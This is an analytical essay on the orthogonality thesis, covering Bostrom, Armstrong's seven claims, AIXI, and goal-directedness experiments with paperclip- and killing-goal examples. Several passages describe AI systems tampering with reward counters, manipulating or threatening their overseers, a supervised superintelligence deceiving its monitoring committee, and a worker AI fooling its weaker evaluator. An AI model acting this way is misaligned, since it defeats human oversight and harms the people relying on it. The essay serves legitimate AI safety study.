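# Can real-world algorithms efficiently pursue any goal? Paperclips, killing and the argument about AI goals

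## The question and the terms it uses

One question in the philosophy of artificial intelligence is whether there is any goal that a very capable algorithm could not have and pursue well. Many people expect a sufficiently clever machine to work out that some goals are pointless or wrong and drop them, which would rule out those goals for capable machines. If they are mistaken, a machine could be extremely good at achieving its goals even when those goals are worthless or terrible.

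In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the view that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The name comes from the axes of a graph. If one axis shows intelligence and the other shows final goals, nearly every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist. An agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a person, a program or perhaps a company.

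Bostrom's examples are deliberately silly. One machine's only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Another calculates decimal places of pi for ever. The best-known example is a machine whose goal is to have as many paperclips as possible in its future light cone, meaning every part of space and time it could ever affect. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) calls this "paperclip maximizer" a stock example and traces it to an earlier Bostrom paper of 2003. Bostrom thought goals like these would be easier to build into a machine than anything resembling human values.

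He qualifies his thesis by allowing that a very dim system might lack the memory to hold a very complicated goal. In a footnote, he adds that the thesis is about what is logically possible. It therefore doesn't imply that someone who knew how to build a superintelligent agent could easily give it a goal of their choosing.

In *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the same Oxford institute as Bostrom, turned the thesis into a challenge. He argued that anyone who denies the thesis must hold that, for some goal G, no efficient real-world algorithm with that goal can exist, and he spelled out seven consequences of that position. The strength of the challenge depends on what "goal", "efficient" and "exist" mean.

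### What it is to have a goal

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so serves another goal. If someone saves money to buy a boat, the money is an instrumental goal, and so is the boat if they want it for solitude. In Armstrong's example, a man with a gun to his head works hard at whatever he is told to do. His final goal is to stay alive and his instrumental goal is now to follow the gunman's orders, but he is exactly as clever as he was before. The orthogonality thesis concerns only final goals. Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share many instrumental ones, such as staying in existence.

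Can software have a goal, or does the goal belong to whoever runs it? Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, accepts that with calculators and compilers, the goal belongs to whoever runs them. He thinks AI agents are different, because when one books the wrong flight, even its operator asks what it was trying to do. Levine treats agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat pursues a temperature, and a chess engine pursues checkmate while planning many moves ahead. Agency in this sense doesn't require feelings or consciousness.

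Armstrong's working test, given in a footnote, is that an agent has a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream whatever the circumstances, making ice cream is presumably one of its goals. He calls the definition informal and the underlying problem very tricky.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close to running this test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had OpenAI's language model GPT-OSS-20B move to a goal square on small grids with varying numbers of walls. They then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the starting square with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to how well the model did, so it was heading for the goal square rather than just repeating moves that suited one layout.

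The same experiment shows how the test can mislead. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key to open it and reached the goal every time, so it handled the instrumental goal correctly. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of its runs. Someone watching only those runs might conclude that its goal was to collect keys. Arghal and colleagues argue that researchers must examine a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

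In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further with thought experiments. In one, a mouse is in a maze with a black hole, and it ends up in the hole wherever it starts and whichever way it runs. They use the case against a newer, more formal definition of goal-directedness, but it counts at least as strongly against Armstrong's, because the mouse reaches a similar outcome from every starting position and there is no reason to think it was pursuing that outcome. They also imagine a stone that craves cheese but, because it cannot move, behaves just like a stone that doesn't.

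The stone matters because having a goal and being able to reach it are different things, and a test that looks only at results runs them together. Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to pull them apart. They first estimate what an agent could achieve on a task if it made full use of its abilities, and then place its actual performance on a scale:

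goal-directedness = (actual score − score from random behaviour) ÷ (score from full use of abilities − score from random behaviour)

Suppose random stacking gives a tower 20 cm high, and an agent whose skills would let it build a 100 cm tower builds one of 80 cm. It has gained 60 cm over random stacking out of a possible 80 cm, so its goal-directedness is 60 ÷ 80, or 0.75. A more skilful agent might have reached two metres, but that does not lower this agent's score.

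The question is whether a real-world algorithm could have any given goal and also pursue it efficiently. A system that wanted paperclips but could do nothing to get them would not be dangerous, and it would not support Armstrong's argument either.

### Policies and utility functions

Two technical terms let us discuss goals without describing anyone's thoughts. A policy is a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it may meet. For example, "When the wire runs low, order more" could be part of a policy for a paperclip factory. Arghal and colleagues write a policy as π(a | s), the probability that the agent takes action a when the world is in state s.

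A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the agent prefers. For a paperclip maker the number could simply be how many paperclips exist. Since actions rarely have certain results, the usual way to score a policy is to weight each outcome's utility by its probability and add up:

EU(π) = Σ P(o | π) × U(o)

Here o runs over the possible outcomes, P(o | π) is the probability of outcome o if the agent follows policy π, and U(o) is the utility of that outcome. A policy with an even chance of 1,000 paperclips or none scores 500, so it beats one that yields 400 for certain.

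In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky reduces the paperclip maker's thinking to two questions of this kind: how many paperclips a given policy would produce, and how to search for a policy that produces many. Neither question is about whether paperclips are worth having. He then separates a weak form of the thesis from a strong one. On the weak form, for any goal that is feasible to plan for, there is a possible agent that pursues it. On the strong form, such an agent need be no harder to build or run than the goal is to achieve.

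Armstrong says there would be little to argue about if every AI consisted of a planner and a utility function written by its programmers, because one function could be swapped for another without changing the planner. But neural networks and people do not have a separate utility function, so he uses a looser definition of having a goal, based on what an agent brings about.

### Why "efficiency" and not "intelligence"

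Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He avoids "rationality" because some philosophers take that word to include good judgement about ends. His example is a character invented by the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain in the normal way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thinks the preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, because his point requires only that such a man could be a brilliant planner.

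Armstrong thinks even "intelligence" has too many connotations. He prefers "efficiency", meaning the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He cites Wang (2011), *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality*, which defines an intelligent system as one that does its best when it has too little of both. Armstrong keeps the familiar words because everyone else uses them, but treats them as synonyms for "efficient". An agent is efficient in this sense if it achieves its goals across varied situations, whether it is a tidy program, a neural network or the product of simulated evolution.

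The substitution changes how the opposing view sounds. It seems plausible enough that all rational beings humans design would follow the same morality, but Armstrong says it seems ridiculous that all superefficient algorithms humans design would accomplish the same task. Changing the words is a good way to expose an assumption, but it proves nothing by itself. If sound judgement about goals turned out to be part of what makes an agent good at planning, efficient agents would have it, whatever we called them.

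Two people can agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about whether a capable algorithm can pursue its goal well, because they set different standards for efficiency. Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about the standard in the comments under the Arbital page. Yudkowsky proposed that the thesis is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources, and about as technologically advanced. Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, under which the gap must shrink to zero as systems grow more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the bar were only 50%, although at that level he would at least say "very likely".

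In this report, an efficient real-world algorithm is a procedure, run on hardware that could physically exist, that achieves its goal well across varied situations with limited time and resources. The threshold is vague, but an agent permanently and badly handicapped by its goal would not count as efficient on any reading.

### Three claims that share a name

"Orthogonality" has been used as a label for three different claims about an agent with some goal G. The first is that such an agent could exist if computing power were unlimited. The second is that it could exist on real hardware and be efficient. The third is that somebody is likely to build one.

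The claim that an agent could pursue any goal is easy to defend if computing is unlimited. AIXI, a mathematical recipe for an ideal reward-seeker that no actual computer could run, works for whatever reward one plugs in. Armstrong begins there, but in the draft of *General purpose intelligence* that he posted online in 2012, he requires only that such agents be physically possible, whether or not humans could or would ever build one. Whether some goal is out of reach for an efficient real-world algorithm is likewise a question about what is physically possible. It can't be settled by pointing to AIXI, which is not efficient in the relevant sense, or by forecasting what AI companies will do.

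People still confuse one level with another. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes two small polls of readers. In one, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to imply no relationship, or only an extremely weak one, between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, and the post notes that some people may have read "no relationship" as "no logical implication". Still, the name encourages the mistake, since many people take "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". If nearly all capable machines turned out kind, capability and kindness would be very strongly correlated, but an efficient paperclip maker could still be possible.

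Several well-known objections are about likelihood. One commenter on Armstrong's draft complained that the space of all possible minds is about as relevant to practical AI as every possible arrangement of a person's molecules is to the children that person might have. This is a fair warning to forecasters, and Armstrong largely accepts it. He writes that for people designing AI, the thesis mainly serves as a warning that high efficiency does not guarantee good goals. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because in evolved creatures intelligence comes with values, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. That is evidence about how minds have arisen so far, but it does not show that an efficient paperclip maker is impossible.

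*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) distinguishes two claims more carefully. It accepts "logical orthogonality", meaning that a genius paperclip maximiser is a possible design, but denies "empirical orthogonality", the idea that such goals would survive realistic training, competition and self-modification. It also objects that the paperclip maximiser is used both to illustrate that intelligence does not guarantee human values and to assume, without argument, that an agent would keep a stupid goal after reflecting on it. That objection is reasonable, but the paper's acceptance of logical orthogonality is vaguer than it looks, because a design that exists mathematically might need more computing power than the universe could supply.

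### Paperclips and killing

Two goals can represent the rest. The first is making paperclips, which is pointless as a final goal, easy to state and count, and harmless to describe. People have no obvious reason to feel strongly about it. If pointlessness alone stopped capable agents from pursuing a goal, making paperclips should be a clear example.

The second is killing people. Few people would call it pointless, as they might call making paperclips, but it is wrong, so it tests the hope that sufficient intelligence brings morality with it. Some humans have also had this goal, whereas nobody is known to have lived for paperclips. Armstrong includes serial killers in his survey of human motives, along with religious saints, firefighters and "instinctive accountants". The skills used in killing can serve other goals too. As Levine remarks, the same drone can deliver a pizza or a bomb.

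A hired killer wants the fee, and a soldier may want the war to end, so for both of them killing is an instrumental goal. A commenter on the 2012 draft pointed out that even some serial killers hate their compulsion and would rather be without it. A reply in the same thread called the passage an existence argument, which needs only one person who fits. That reasoning is correct, but the person must kill for the sake of killing, and not for the thrill or relief that follows. The condition is easier to state for an artificial agent, which has killing as a final goal if it prefers outcomes in which people die even when their deaths bring it nothing else.

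## Armstrong's argument that no ordinary goal is out of reach

Armstrong begins with agents that have unlimited computing power and works towards machines that people might build. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal, as long as the goal is not too complicated for an agent to hold and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence. This thesis is narrower than Bostrom's. Making paperclips and killing people both meet its conditions, so if Armstrong's argument works, an efficient real-world algorithm could pursue either.

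### Agents with unlimited computing power

Armstrong starts by turning goals into rewards. If progress towards a goal is measurable, an agent can receive a reward for achieving it and nothing otherwise. The question is then whether some agent is good at collecting rewards whatever they are for. His main example is AIXI, which Hutter (2003) proposed in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

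AIXI works in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action, then receives an observation and a number, the reward. It does not know what sort of world it is in, so it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, and treats each one as a hypothesis about the world. Shorter programs count for more, with each extra bit of length halving a program's weight. AIXI then follows the policy with the highest weighted total of future reward:

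chosen policy = the π that maximises Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × V(π, q)

The sum runs over all programs q that fit the history so far, and ℓ(q) is the length of q in bits. V(π, q) is r_k + … + r_m, the total reward that policy π would collect from the current cycle k to the final cycle m if q were the true world.

Suppose only two programs fit everything AIXI has seen, one 10 bits long and the other 12. The shorter gets a weight of 1/1,024 and the longer 1/4,096. Pulling a lever would earn a total reward of 1 if the shorter program is correct and nothing if the longer one is. Leaving it alone would earn 3 if the longer program is correct and nothing if the shorter one is. Multiplying each reward by its program's weight gives pulling the lever a score of 1/1,024, or 4/4,096, and leaving it alone a score of 3/4,096, so AIXI pulls the lever.

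The goal enters this calculation only through the rewards. Someone could give AIXI one unit of reward for each paperclip or for each death, and the weighting of hypotheses and the search for a policy would stay the same. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) makes this explicit by listing AIXI's components: a replaceable utility function, the prior (the initial weights on hypotheses), and the sets of possible actions and observations.

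Even reversing an agent's goal doesn't make it less intelligent. Leike and Hutter point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a perfect reward-maximiser into a perfect reward-minimiser, which they call AIXI's twin sister. If the reward measures how many people are alive, the maximiser protects people and the minimiser kills them.

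Specifying the reward may still be hard. Hutter observes that unlimited computing power would make it trivial to play perfect chess but not to drive a car, partly because someone would first have to define good driving.

No computer can run AIXI. A program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but nobody could ever be sure that it had settled. Hutter therefore designed a computable variant, AIXItl, which competes with all programs up to l bits long that take at most t steps per cycle. Before it acts, it checks every proof up to a certain length and keeps the programs proven never to overestimate their own expected reward. In each cycle, it runs those programs and takes the action recommended by the one with the highest estimate.

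This takes time of order t·2^l per cycle. A program of 1,000 bits is about as long as a short text message, but there are 2^1,000 strings of that length, a number with 302 digits. The observable universe has about 10^80 atoms, so no physical machine could try every string. Checking the proofs beforehand takes even longer, because a proof about a program is typically much longer than the program. Hutter calls the factor 2^l unreasonably large and thinks a direct implementation could handle toy problems at best.

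Armstrong also mentions Gödel machines, computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for programs that rewrite their own code once they have proved that the rewrite would serve their goal. A commenter on Armstrong's 2012 draft doubted that either AIXItl or a Gödel machine would be intelligent even with unlimited resources. A Gödel machine has to rely on the proofs that its rewritten self will produce, and Löb's theorem limits how far a formal system can prove that its own proofs are reliable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a "Gödel prior", a choice of initial weights that stops AIXItl from taking any action.

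### What AIXI leaves open

In the 2012 draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI works for any utility function. Another commenter told him that this was false, because AIXI can maximise only functions of its own inputs. Armstrong thanked the commenter for the correction and wrote about reward signals instead in the 2013 paper.

If a paperclip counter supplies AIXI's reward, AIXI has no preference between filling a warehouse with paperclips and tampering with the counter. If it is rewarded for reports of deaths, forged reports are enough. Hutter acknowledges that a sufficiently intelligent agent might manipulate or threaten the people who reward it, or break into its own reward feedback. He expects AIXI to resist breaking into its feedback, though, because doing so would be unlikely to help it survive.

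Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace the reward with a much wider class of utility functions, which score the agent's whole history of actions and inputs. They prove that a best policy exists if the utility function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future cannot make a large difference on their own. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. For example, if an agent must eventually ring a bell but scores higher the later it does so, it can always do better by waiting another day. The agent can have many goals besides reward, but it still scores its own actions and inputs, so a perfect illusion of paperclips would satisfy it.

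Yudkowsky concedes in his Arbital entry that it would be hard to make AIXItl care about something in its environment, such as creating a huge diamond. He replies that the orthogonality thesis requires only that some possible design exists for each goal, not that every design suits every goal. That is fair, but it means that AIXI can't be used to establish the thesis for goals about the world.

Armstrong describes another unlimited agent that does better here. He imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that uses the laws of physics to compute what would follow from each possible action, and advises an obedient agent inside. Since it computes the future of the world itself, it could count real paperclips, though someone would have to specify which arrangements of atoms are paperclips.

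Armstrong also calls AIXI the best agent there is, more successful than any other up to a finite constant, which is too strong. Hutter's own paper describes a pair of worlds in which the agent's first action sends it either to "heaven", with full reward forever, or to "hell", with none. The action that leads to heaven in one world leads to hell in the other, so no agent can do well in both. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) makes the precise claim that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior.

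That prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or more exactly of universal computer, because this choice determines how long each program is. For any policy that a computer could follow, however foolish, Leike and Hutter construct a language that gives a large weight to the hypothesis that any departure from the policy leads to hell. AIXI then sticks to the policy as long as it expects even a small reward from it, and because it never departs, it never gets any evidence against the hypothesis. In one of their examples, AIXI predicts only a third of a string of binary digits correctly, which is worse than tossing a coin. With another choice of language, doing nothing counts as almost the most intelligent policy. They conclude that any meaningful optimality result for AIXI must be relative to the choice of universal computer.

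This weakens Armstrong's claim that a supremely capable agent exists for every goal, since AIXI may be hopeless if someone picks the wrong language. But it gives little support to the view that goals and intelligence go together, because the construction works whatever the rewards are for. The same dogma could cripple a paperclip maker or a philanthropist.

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI's hypotheses cover only worlds of a certain degree of computability, and that AIXI itself falls outside that class. It therefore cannot consider a world that contains another AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to prove such failures rigorously. A real machine has parts that can break, and other machines like it may be nearby, so scaling AIXI down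 would not be enough to produce a real-world agent.

The most damaging objection is about efficiency. Christiano (2015) asked whether "arbitrarily powerful" was meant to include an arbitrarily dumb search with an arbitrarily large amount of computing power. He thought unlimited agents could probably have any goal, although he found even that "a bit dicey", and he said we can't conclude anything about efficiency from it.

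Hutter's paper supports him. It explains that AIXI could easily crack an encrypted message, even one whose only known solution takes astronomically long to compute, because its performance is measured only by how many cycles it needs to learn from, not by how much it computes. AIXI therefore uses knowledge efficiently but not resources, and efficiency in Armstrong's sense requires both. AIXItl is hardly better, since it finds good actions by trying everything. An exhaustive search works equally well for any goal, but we can infer little from that about algorithms that have to take short cuts.

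### From an unlimited designer to a real machine

Armstrong recognises that his unlimited agents are either impossible or would need absurd amounts of computing power, so he tries to extend his argument to real ones with a thought experiment. He imagines giving an AIXI-like agent some goal G and having it design and train an AI that could exist in our world and would accomplish G. The designer would use its vast intelligence to make that AI as effective as possible. The result would be the efficient real-world algorithm we were looking for, even though the designer itself could never exist.

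An unlimited designer could find the best machine for G, because a computer of a given size can hold only finitely many programs and the designer could work out what each would do. But if no efficient algorithm can have goal G, even the best machine will be inefficient, and the experiment will not support Armstrong's argument. He writes that the trained AI can exist "if the super-agent can succeed", and someone who thinks G is out of reach will deny that it can. The experiment is useful mainly because it rules out lack of skill or money as reasons for failure, so anyone who denies that the machine is possible has to argue that the goal itself is the obstacle.

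An agent can also be effective at G without having G as its final goal. Suppose that all agents who wanted paperclips for their own sake had some hidden defect. A designer who cared only about the number of paperclips would avoid such agents. The designer might instead build a machine whose final goal was to stay switched on, and arrange for it to stay on only while it made paperclips. By Armstrong's informal test, which is based only on outcomes, this machine has the goal of making paperclips. By a stricter test, making paperclips is only its instrumental goal. The difference matters to philosophers, but it doesn't make the machine less dangerous.

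### Why would only some goals have efficient versions?

The Arbital entry approaches the same gap by considering what a critic would have to believe. Mathematical descriptions of agents with unlimited computing power exist for any goal. Researchers have also described agents that remain stable when they reason about themselves, and have gradually reduced the computing power these need. By early 2017 the latest version's running time was roughly doubly exponential in the size of the statements it reasoned about. For a size of 10, that would be about 2^(2^10) steps, another number with more than 300 digits. These agents are still far too slow to be practical, but all of the designs allow any choice of utility function.

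Anyone who thinks that every efficient AI will value all sapient life must therefore believe that, as researchers make these algorithms more efficient, the improvements will work for the question "Which policies protect all sapient life?" but fail for the question "Which policies lead to the most paperclips?" Yudkowsky knows of no reason to expect this. Answering either question requires predicting what will happen, and the same facts about steel, electricity and human behaviour apply to both.

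I'd call this symmetry reply persuasive if the opponent thinks intelligence brings kindness with it, but it isn't a proof.

Practical algorithms are fast because they exploit the peculiarities of a problem, and nobody has shown that every goal has peculiarities to exploit. The reply also doesn't address other ways in which goals might differ. Christiano suspects that superintelligent systems might be able to pursue only goals that resemble internal reinforcement. If the thesis is false, he thinks the goal these systems can't pursue is much more likely to be human values than paperclips, which wouldn't make anyone safer.

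One commenter on Armstrong's draft proposed a physical reason why some goals might not work. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a large machine must consist of many parts that act partly on their own. If two parts are 300 kilometres apart and each performs a billion steps a second, each completes about a million steps before a signal from the other can arrive. The commenter suggested that under some goals the parts would fight each other or fail to think together. The commenter also suggested that there may be only a few good ways to organise such a machine, and that these may look much like morality, the rules that let people live together.

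The objection is a good one against goals that refer to the agent itself. If each part wants to maximise its own reward, or to be the last agent left running, the parts have a reason to fight. But parts that all want as many paperclips as possible, no matter who makes them, have no such reason. Like the parts of a kind machine, they may disagree about the facts. They would also need rules for sharing information and dividing up work, which they could adopt because the rules lead to more paperclips. A machine that killed people could prevent conflict among its parts in the same way, since the parts can be honest with each other without being kind to anyone else.

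### Seven consequences of saying that a goal is out of reach

Armstrong next lists what someone must accept if they say that some goal G is out of reach:

1. No efficient real-world algorithm can have goal G.
2. A being that had goal G, and unlimited intelligence, time and resources, would still fail to design such an algorithm.
3. A human society that badly wanted to design one would also fail, even with a million years, enormous resources and a deep knowledge of AI.
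4. A rich human society that badly wanted to achieve G itself would fail to do so.
5. Every possible alien society would fail too.
6. No programme of rewards and penalties could train a highly efficient agent to pursue G.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressure could ever produce one.

He calls these extraordinarily strong claims and says that the fourth seems to contradict everything we know about human nature. He also admits that the last six follow from the first and serve only to show how strong it is. If no such algorithm can exist, nobody can design, train or evolve one. A critic with a good argument for the first claim therefore needs no separate arguments for the others, and it would be wrong to multiply the seven improbabilities together as if they were independent.

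If claim 1 implies claim 6, then a single training method that produces an efficient agent with goal G refutes claim 1 for that goal. So does a single successful design or a single evolved species. Armstrong therefore needs only one success for each goal, by whichever route is easiest.

Claims 4 and 5 rely on the extra assumption that a whole society can be treated as an algorithm. Armstrong defends this by saying that every known law of nature is algorithmic, with some randomness, and that people and their institutions obey those laws. The society would also have to be efficient. If it reached G only after wasting most of its resources, claim 4 would be false but claim 1 might still be true.

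A commenter objected that the claims about human societies count against Armstrong, since very few goals would be acceptable to a society in the long run. People would not devote themselves to paperclips for a million years, let alone to killing one another. A footnote in the 2013 paper supplies a motive. A powerful and truthful being tells the society to design an algorithm with goal G, and promises great rewards for success and total destruction for failure. The being adds that nobody will ever use the algorithm, so there is no moral objection to designing it. A reader of Armstrong's 2013 post pointed out that this combines a threat with an offer, and that the difference could matter to some agents, since a society that refused on principle to give in to threats might still accept the offer.

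The footnote deals with the objection to claim 3, where the society only has to design something. It works less well for claim 4, where the society has to achieve G. If G is killing people, promising that nobody will use the algorithm doesn't help, because the society itself must do the killing. History suggests that many people will do it, and Armstrong mentions that some have organised the logistics of genocide as part of a job. But a society that kills for pay has killing as an instrumental goal, so its success shows that the task is feasible without showing that an efficient agent could want it for its own sake.

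Another commenter noticed that the list makes the opposing view seem to claim more than it does. Each of the seven claims sounds incredible when G is a goal chosen at random, but the critic says only that *some* goal, out of an enormous number, satisfies all seven. The commenter is right, so no number of examples can establish the thesis for every goal. But a critic who wants to show that capable machines cannot have the goals of making paperclips or killing still has to defend all seven claims about those goals in particular.

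### Building a machine with human-level abilities

In the rest of his paper, Armstrong asks whether people could build agents with arbitrary goals, assuming they can build AI at all. He focuses on designs that lack a separate utility function.

Armstrong begins with human motives, arguing that if anyone has ever had a goal, people who can build human-level AI can build one with that goal. The clearest case is a whole brain emulation, a digital copy of a particular person's mind. From there, engineers could push the goal further, for instance by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour, or they could run societies of AIs under different social pressures. They might even edit a goal directly. Armstrong imagines a charity worker who is obsessed with saving lives in distant countries but has no wish to meet the people saved. Replacing "saving lives" with "maximising the number of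 paperclips in the universe" would produce a dedicated paperclip maker.

An emulation of a murderer would copy everything else in his mind along with the desire to kill. That might include a fear of prison, a taste for alcohol and love for his mother, any of which could interfere with the killing. The operation on the charity worker is riskier, because it assumes that the goal of saving lives is stored in one place in the mind and that nothing else depends on it. If the worker's energy comes from sympathy, it may not survive the change. Armstrong admits that this step is more speculative.

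He also suggests some cruder methods. Engineers could add random errors to an AI and then use evolution to restore its abilities, which would undo only part of the change in its goals. They could combine two AIs into one that pursues a negotiated mixture of their goals. They could also build an "anti-agent", whose only goal is to frustrate some other agent, even a dead one. Engineers couldn't control which goal the random errors produced, and a mixture may satisfy neither side. The anti-agent is more interesting because it needs no new skills. For example, the anti-agent of a doctor's AI could kill patients using what that AI knows about keeping them alive.

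Armstrong's most general construction is based on the example of a man with a gun to his head. People have far more varied instrumental goals than final ones, since they will do almost anything under threat or for money. Armstrong therefore combines the equivalents of the gunman and the victim in one program. The first part measures progress towards G and punishes or erases the second if there isn't enough. The second part is a human-level AI that cares above all about its own survival. The first part can be quite stupid, because it only has to measure progress. In a gentler version, it rewards the second part through an internal channel, as an employer pays wages. Armstrong adds that if the second part is anything like a human, it may adopt the goal as its own, as some hostages come to sympathise with their captors.

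This should work for any goal that is easy to measure and hard to fake. But the working part is cleverer than the part that watches it, and has a strong incentive to deceive it. A threatened AI might find it easier to interfere with the paperclip counter than to make paperclips, which is also AIXI's problem. Making the measuring part cleverer would help, but someone would then have to explain how that part came to have G as a goal. Unless the working part adopts G, G is a final goal only of the program as a whole, and only if we accept a loose definition of "goal".

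### Building a machine with greater abilities

Armstrong thinks his thesis is most vulnerable when the AI is more intelligent than any human, because whatever process creates such a system might be unable to produce one with certain goals. His best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. A human-level AI with goal G could think of possible actions, ask the Oracle what each would lead to, and take the one that best achieves G. Together, the two AIs would form a superintelligent system with goal G.

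The argument is powerful because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions. Someone who denies that the combined system is possible has to say that only agents with certain goals can have this skill, and that they would lose it if their goals changed. For example, a machine that could predict exactly how a factory would behave would have to lose that ability if it came to want paperclips, which would be strange.

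The combination could still fall short of a real superintelligence. If the adviser only evaluates plans, the modest AI has to come up with them. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10^20 possible plans, and asking about them all at a million questions a second would take about three million years. The modest AI could instead ask which plan would produce the most paperclips, but then the adviser is doing the planning, and a critic may doubt that such an adviser could exist without goals of its own. An adviser that cared about people might refuse to help with a killing, or give a misleading answer. Armstrong avoids this by assuming that the adviser is accurate. The modest AI must also understand the answers well enough to tell which outcome it prefers, which is easy for counting paperclips but may be much harder for a subtler goal.

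In another of his constructions, a large committee of human-level AIs devoted to G supervises a superintelligence and checks everything it does. The construction fails if the superintelligence can always trick the committee. Armstrong accepts that a "fantastically superhuman" AI might do that, so the argument covers only moderately superhuman systems, or a world in which extra intelligence brings diminishing returns.

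He also proposes to exploit an AI that already has good goals. Its operators would promise a human-loving AI something wonderful if it pursues G for a day, switch it off that evening without keeping the promise, and start a fresh copy the next morning. He says this would fail only if there were an algorithm that does certain things when it will stay on afterwards, but no algorithm that does the same things when it won't. But the AI has to believe the promise, and a superintelligence might well guess what happened to yesterday's copy. If G is killing people, it may also be impossible to offer a human-loving AI anything good enough. Armstrong concedes that such tricks may or may not work, depending on the details, but argues that his opponents must say that no trick would work.

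Armstrong says that his results make the thesis more likely for agents that people could build, but do not prove it. He claims only that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals. He also distinguishes two ways he could be wrong. "Incompleteness" means that no superintelligence people could design could have goals from certain large categories. The stronger claim, convergence, is that all such machines would end up with one of a small set of goals. Armstrong thinks his arguments make convergence very unlikely. If designers often fail to give a machine the goal they intended, he sees no reason to expect the failures to lead to a few particular goals, since accidents and faulty work could just as well produce a much wider variety. He thinks his arguments have less force against incompleteness, because some types of goal might be possible in theory but unreachable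 in practice.

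## Goals that no algorithm can pursue well

There are some goals that no algorithm can pursue well, as defenders of the orthogonality thesis admit. Armstrong writes that the thesis is false if we take it literally, and he sets aside the goals that make it false. Yudkowsky adds more exceptions in his Arbital entry. If any of these exceptions covered paperclips or killing, Armstrong's argument would fail for those goals, so we need to know exactly why algorithms can't pursue each of the exceptions well.

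### Contradictions and goals about the agent's own intelligence

Yudkowsky's simplest example is the goal of making the number of apples on a table both even and odd. No number is both, so intelligence can't help an algorithm achieve the goal.

Other goals are consistent but refer to the agent's own intelligence. Armstrong imagines an agent that wants to be much less efficient. It could easily succeed, perhaps by deleting some of its own code, but then it would no longer be an efficient agent. He accepts that it could start at any level of intelligence but says it wouldn't stay there long, and he finds it hard to see how it could have become intelligent. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014) gives the similar example of a system programmed to make itself stupider to explain why Bostrom wrote "more or less any final goal" rather than "any".

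Armstrong also excludes goals that refer to intelligence indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. This exclusion may be broader than he needs, because a clever agent could impress those people by pretending to be stupid.

His most technical example comes from logic. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules that allow a machine to check every proof. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to write, for any such system that covers basic arithmetic, a statement that amounts to "this system cannot prove this statement". If the system proved it, the statement would be false. A system that proves only truths therefore can't prove it, which makes the statement true. A stronger system can prove it, but that system has a similar statement of its own that it can't prove.

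Suppose an agent's abilities correspond to a formal system, and becoming more intelligent means moving to a stronger one. The agent wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. The stronger system can prove everything the agent can, but it can't prove its own Gödel statement, so the agent can't prove it either. If the agent upgrades itself, its goal then refers to a still more intelligent version with a different Gödel statement. A human mathematician might assume that the more intelligent version proves only truths, from which the statement follows, but this agent wants a proof without that assumption.

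### Goals that are too big for the agent

An agent also can't function if its goal would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what the goal is, so Armstrong excludes both kinds of goal.

A commenter on his 2012 draft pointed out that most goals are like this, or worse. If a goal is any ranking of the possible states of the world, and there are infinitely many states, then there are uncountably many goals, too many for even an infinite list to include. An infinite list could include every description, because descriptions are finite strings of symbols. Almost all goals therefore have no description.

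The problem arises even when the number of possible worlds is finite. Suppose 300 yes-or-no facts were enough to describe a world completely. There would then be 2^300 possible worlds, or about 2 × 10^90. Specifying a goal that divided them into good and bad with no pattern would take one bit for each world, far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe.

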